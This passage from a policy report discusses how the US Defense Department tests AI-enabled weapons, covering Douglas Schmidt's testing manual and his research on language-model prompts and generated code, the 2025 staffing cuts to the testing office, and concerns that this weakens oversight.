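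After fielding, the program manager needs criteria that trigger new testing. The test organizations must support timely detection of data drift, as well as safeguards such as automatic alerts and a return to an earlier version. Schmidt had also wanted the plan to cover a model's retirement. Testers would need to establish when recalibration no longer restores acceptable performance, so that an obsolete model is not left in service for lack of a plan to remove it. The manual requires a long-term sustainment plan but does not mention retirement.

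The Director can approve exceptions to the manual, including these duties, for any program under the office's oversight, so its force depends partly on who holds the office. The manual also leaves much of the method to others. CSIAC (2025), one of the department's information centers, explains in slides on the department's testing policies that manuals set requirements and guidebooks describe how to meet them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in February 2025, but it came from the separate office responsible for developmental testing.

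The manual and Schmidt's keynote slides describe how to look for certain faults, but neither reports how any AI-enabled system performed in a test of this kind. Only results from real programs could show whether testers find the faults this way.

The manual was probably still in force in the spring of 2026, though its status at the end of the year is unconfirmed. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the department's acquisition university, lists the parent instruction, 5000.98, under its original date of 9 December 2024 and shows no replacement through 8 April 2026. The department's new name, the Department of War, does not by itself mean that the manual has lapsed, since the department's *DoW Issuances* lists older manuals with the "DoD" prefix beside new ones with "DoW". However, related rules have changed. The department replaced its process for setting weapon requirements in January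 2026, and in April it amended the instruction that governs the acquisition pathways the manual applies to.

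## Schmidt's generative AI research and the automation of testing

Schmidt recommended generative AI to testers even though the 2024 manual left it out. The two positions are compatible because testing AI means finding out whether an AI-enabled weapon works, while using AI to test means having software draft plans, write test cases or search through test results, for a weapon that may contain no AI. Testers can correct a bad draft before the test begins, but a crew in combat may have no time to correct a bad recommendation. The two tasks overlap when testers accept an AI tool's assessment without checking it, because they then need evidence that the tool works.

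### From shipboard software to language models

Schmidt earned two degrees in sociology before his doctorate in computer science. DOT&E's biography lists his main field as distributed real-time and embedded systems. In these systems, software runs on several connected computers inside a machine such as a ship or an aircraft, and it has to respond on time because a late answer can be as harmful as a wrong one. Some faults appear only when several computers are busy at once, so engineers who test each computer separately may never see them.

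He led the development of the ADAPTIVE Communication Environment, a free and widely used set of components for building such software. The components implement "patterns", which are reusable solutions to recurring design problems.

Much of this work involved testing. Schmidt told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he evaluated mission software for fighter aircraft in the 1990s, including the reliability of cockpit functions. In the early 2000s he managed programs at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research, and led efforts to validate technologies for Navy shipboard computing and Air Force targeting. As chief technology officer of the Software Engineering Institute, he oversaw software-testing and cybersecurity projects. He later made independent technical assessments of missile programs. At Vanderbilt he was associate provost for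 research from 2018 to 2022 and founding co-director of the Data Science Institute, according to Vanderbilt University's *Douglas Schmidt*.

### Prompt patterns

Schmidt turned to language models soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In early 2023 Jules White, Schmidt and their colleagues published *A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT*, which applies the idea of software patterns to prompts, the instructions that users give a language model. A prompt pattern is a reusable way of writing instructions to solve a recurring problem. For each of the catalog's 16 patterns, White and colleagues describe the problem, list the ideas that a prompt must convey, give an example and discuss the consequences. Users can choose their own wording as long as it conveys those ideas.

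One of the 16, the Fact Check List, deals with a model's tendency to produce fluent but false statements. The user tells the model to end each answer with a list of the facts that would undermine the answer if they were wrong, then checks the list against other sources.

A tester might use this pattern when asking for a draft plan to test a radar. The model would write the plan and then list its assumptions, such as a radar range of 200 kilometers and an enemy with one type of jammer. The tester could compare these with the specification and the intelligence reports, which is quicker than searching a 40-page plan for them. But the model does not verify the assumptions it lists, and it may leave out the one that is wrong. A tester who checks only the list could then approve a bad plan with more confidence than without it.

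The catalog's evidence consists of worked examples. White and colleagues did not run a controlled experiment comparing answers with and without a pattern, so the paper gives no estimate of how many errors the Fact Check List prevents. The examples also come from the ChatGPT of early 2023, which much stronger models have since replaced. The catalog is best read as an early attempt to give users a shared vocabulary for prompting.

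### AI for programming and software tests

White, Schmidt and colleagues extended the method to software engineering in *ChatGPT Prompt Patterns for Improving Code Quality, Refactoring, Requirements Elicitation, and Software Design* (2023). One pattern has the model simulate a system before it is built, so that users can try it and notice missing requirements. Another has the model look for ambiguities in a specification. Both could help operational testers, who often discover that a requirement is vague only when they try to measure it.

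*Evaluating the Performance of LLM-Generated Code for ChatGPT-4 and AutoGen Along with Top-Rated Human Solutions* (2024), by Elnashar, Schmidt and colleagues, compares code written by ChatGPT-4 with the top-rated human answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. ChatGPT-4 wrote 100 solutions to each of a set of programming problems, and the best of the 100 matched or beat the human answers.

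The comparison favored the model by giving it 100 attempts against one. Generating many attempts is still a sensible way to use an inexpensive tool, provided someone can tell which is best. That takes seconds for a short program but may take weeks on a test range for a drone's navigation software, and no language model can shorten those tests merely by producing more candidates.

A model can also write the tests, but they should not be the only check on code the same model wrote. Suppose a specification requires a drone to turn back if its battery runs low or it loses contact with its operator. A model that misreads "or" as "and" will write code that ignores a low battery while the radio link holds. If the same model writes the tests, it may repeat the mistake there, and the faulty code will pass.

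After leaving office, Schmidt returned to the subject in *Software Testing in the Generative Artificial Intelligence Era*, a July 2025 article in IEEE's magazine *Computer*. Schmidt, Guertin and John Robert of the Software Engineering Institute draw on that article in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026). They recommend that testers check AI-written software with adversarial stress tests and continuous monitoring, and point out that AI gives testers more to test because it speeds up developers.

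Schmidt is now the first dean of William & Mary's School of Computing, Data Sciences & Physics. William & Mary (2024) announced the appointment on 3 October 2024, while he was still Director.

### What the directors wanted to automate

Behler wanted automated tests for software, and Guertin wanted them to keep pace with rapid releases. Schmidt extended automation to the testers' planning, analysis and reporting. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that digital tools would take over routine tasks and free staff for harder analysis, and that the office needed to process very large datasets quickly at several levels of classification.

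All three thought the office needed more skilled people. Behler warned of a lack of skills for testing new technologies, and Guertin's strategy listed difficulty finding talent among its main pressures. Schmidt promised to build, train and retain a skilled workforce while introducing the new tools. His November 2024 slides, published by SERC, called for centralizing the search for testing talent across the department.

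As Director in July 2022, Guertin issued a report on digital twins (detailed simulations of particular systems) and automated verification. In their 2026 paper, Schmidt and Guertin cite it for the judgment that automation for realistic operational testing was still at the prototype stage. Language models have become far better at writing code and tests since that report, but a realistic simulation also needs validated physics and live data, which a better model cannot supply by itself.

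Schmidt and Guertin describe how hard this was for the F-35 fighter. Its Joint Simulation Environment was supposed to reproduce combat that would be too expensive or dangerous to stage on a range. The developers underestimated the task, abandoned their first design and started again. The second version enabled the aircraft to enter full-rate production, but it came into use only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 F-35s. Testers could still find faults by then, but correcting them cost more.

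Schmidt and Guertin also imagine AI running large simulations overnight and flagging anomalies for people to review in the morning. Suppose such a tool examines 10,000 runs and flags 200, but misses 20 real failures among the other 9,800. If testers check 300 of the unflagged runs at random, they have about a 54% chance of finding none of the 20. Checking the tool therefore takes a lot of skilled labor, at least until it has a long record of reliable results.

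### The order to shrink the office

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the reorganization on 27 May 2025, less than five months after Schmidt left. According to the memorandum, quoted in Military Times (2025), an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth presented the change as support for an "America First" defense strategy and expected it to save $300 million a year.

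The order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. It also ended contractor support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* put the number of contractors at 100 to 200. After a 60-day "acclimation period", the head of the office could ask the Deputy Secretary for more money.

Sources disagree about how many people worked there before. Military Times reported 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorized civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, and attributes the figures to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 authorized posts. All three agree on the 30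 civilian posts that remained. GAO's table also shows a partial recovery by January 2026:

| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
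| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The contractors mattered as much as the civil servants. Many worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that also managed the office's test data. CBS News obtained a letter in which the institute's president told employees that the Pentagon had terminated all of the institute's tasks for the office. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months. Evaluators need old test results to combine them with new evidence about an updated AI system.

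Schmidt discussed the order in a podcast interview on 26 June 2025. According to the episode description in Fed Gov Today's *The Pentagon's AI Gamble* (2025), he thought automation and AI were promising but needed substantial research investment before they could reliably replace human expertise. He also worried about testing cheap, quickly fielded systems from companies new to defense work while the office was losing staff and institutional memory.

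That September, Schmidt made the case at greater length with his predecessor, Guertin, in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025). They accepted that the smaller office would have to automate, but objected to removing experienced testers before reliable tools exist, because the department may end up with neither. They wanted developers to validate the testing tools extensively and added, "No black-box algorithm should certify a weapon without human judgment."

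Both men had led the office they were defending, so one would expect them to oppose the cuts. Their caution about automation is more persuasive, because both had promoted automation in office and Schmidt's recent research had focused on AI for programming and testing.

### "Automation everywhere", with live testing

President Trump nominated Amy Henninger, a computer engineer whose doctorate emphasized AI and who had been the office's senior adviser on software and cybersecurity. At the confirmation hearing on 31 July 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren said the office's staff had been cut by 74% and its budget by 80%. She called the cuts "a dangerous decision" and doubted that Henninger would have the resources to do the job.

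In the transcript in Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Nominee to Lead Weapons Testing Office Commits to Exposing the Truth* (2025), Henninger promised to tell the committee the truth, including about the limitations of any test. Warren also asked for reports that told the public as much as possible, and Henninger agreed, "To the maximum extent possible." Henninger would not promise to oversee every program Congress requested, but offered to consider all suggestions.

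Henninger proposed automating software testing to address the shortage of people. In Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants*, she said that only 5 to 10 percent of the systems the office oversees are purely hardware. She argued that the office had been adapting an old process that it could expand only by adding people, and that automated software testing would remove that limit. She promised to press for automation everywhere she could, but said, "I don't ever foresee a day where we will have no live testing."

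Henninger proposed that testers simulate what they already know and test live what they do not. This works well for a familiar missile on a new aircraft. It is harder to apply to an AI model, because testers may not know which conditions are new to the model. A change of background that seems trivial to a person could make a vision model fail. Testers who assumed they understood that condition would test it only in a simulation that also overlooked the problem.

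Much of Henninger's written testimony, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*, repeats Schmidt's almost word for word, including the passage on tools for routine tasks. Unlike Schmidt, she proposes a new concept of operations for the office, in which it would help enhance weapons as well as validate them. That would worsen the longstanding concern about testers' independence, because a small staff would find it harder to assign different people to the two tasks.

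### Capacity to test AI in 2026

The Senate confirmed Henninger in December 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025), and she took office on 23 March 2026 (DOT&E, *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*). GAO's latest staff count, from two months earlier, was 45 authorized civilian posts, some of which may have been vacant. In June 2026 DOT&E was still analyzing its workforce and workload in response to an inquiry from Congress.

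The office also oversees fewer programs, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Even so, action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. They said this increased the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. This was the judgment of people whose workload had grown, and GAO did not count the weapons that had actually reached troops this way. Breaking Defense noted that one of the gaps in expertise was in electronic warfare, a field where the office had already identified AI-enabled systems as a test case.

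Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programs on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs. Officers told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid testing requirements.

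The department has been adopting generative AI quickly. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that U.S. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven targeting system, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The department's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing rules not set by statute, presumably including those in Schmidt's manual. Kane and Chaudhry support removing outdated barriers but argue that the department has not built a matching capacity to evaluate what it adopts.

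Other parts of the department cannot easily fill the gap. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that a separate office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026.

Defenders of the reorganization point to savings and speed. In DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report*, the office's leadership wrote that it had reset priorities to focus on its statutory duties and was committed to being more adaptive and timely. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. By January, the cyber assessment program, whose skills are probably the closest to those needed for AI, had recovered nine of its original 10 posts. These are reasonable points, but faster testing is better only if it still finds faults.

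Outsiders now have less material for judging that. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in a letter to Hegseth that by 31 July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Terrill (2026) wrote in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the removal covered all the public reports on the site. The removal is hard to reconcile with Henninger's promise to inform the public as fully as possible.

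Warren and Norcross also asked how the office would measure its own performance, including on duties that automation and AI might take over. Counting finished reports would reward speed alone. The office could instead give its staff and tools data from past tests in which earlier teams found serious faults, then record how many of those faults they find.
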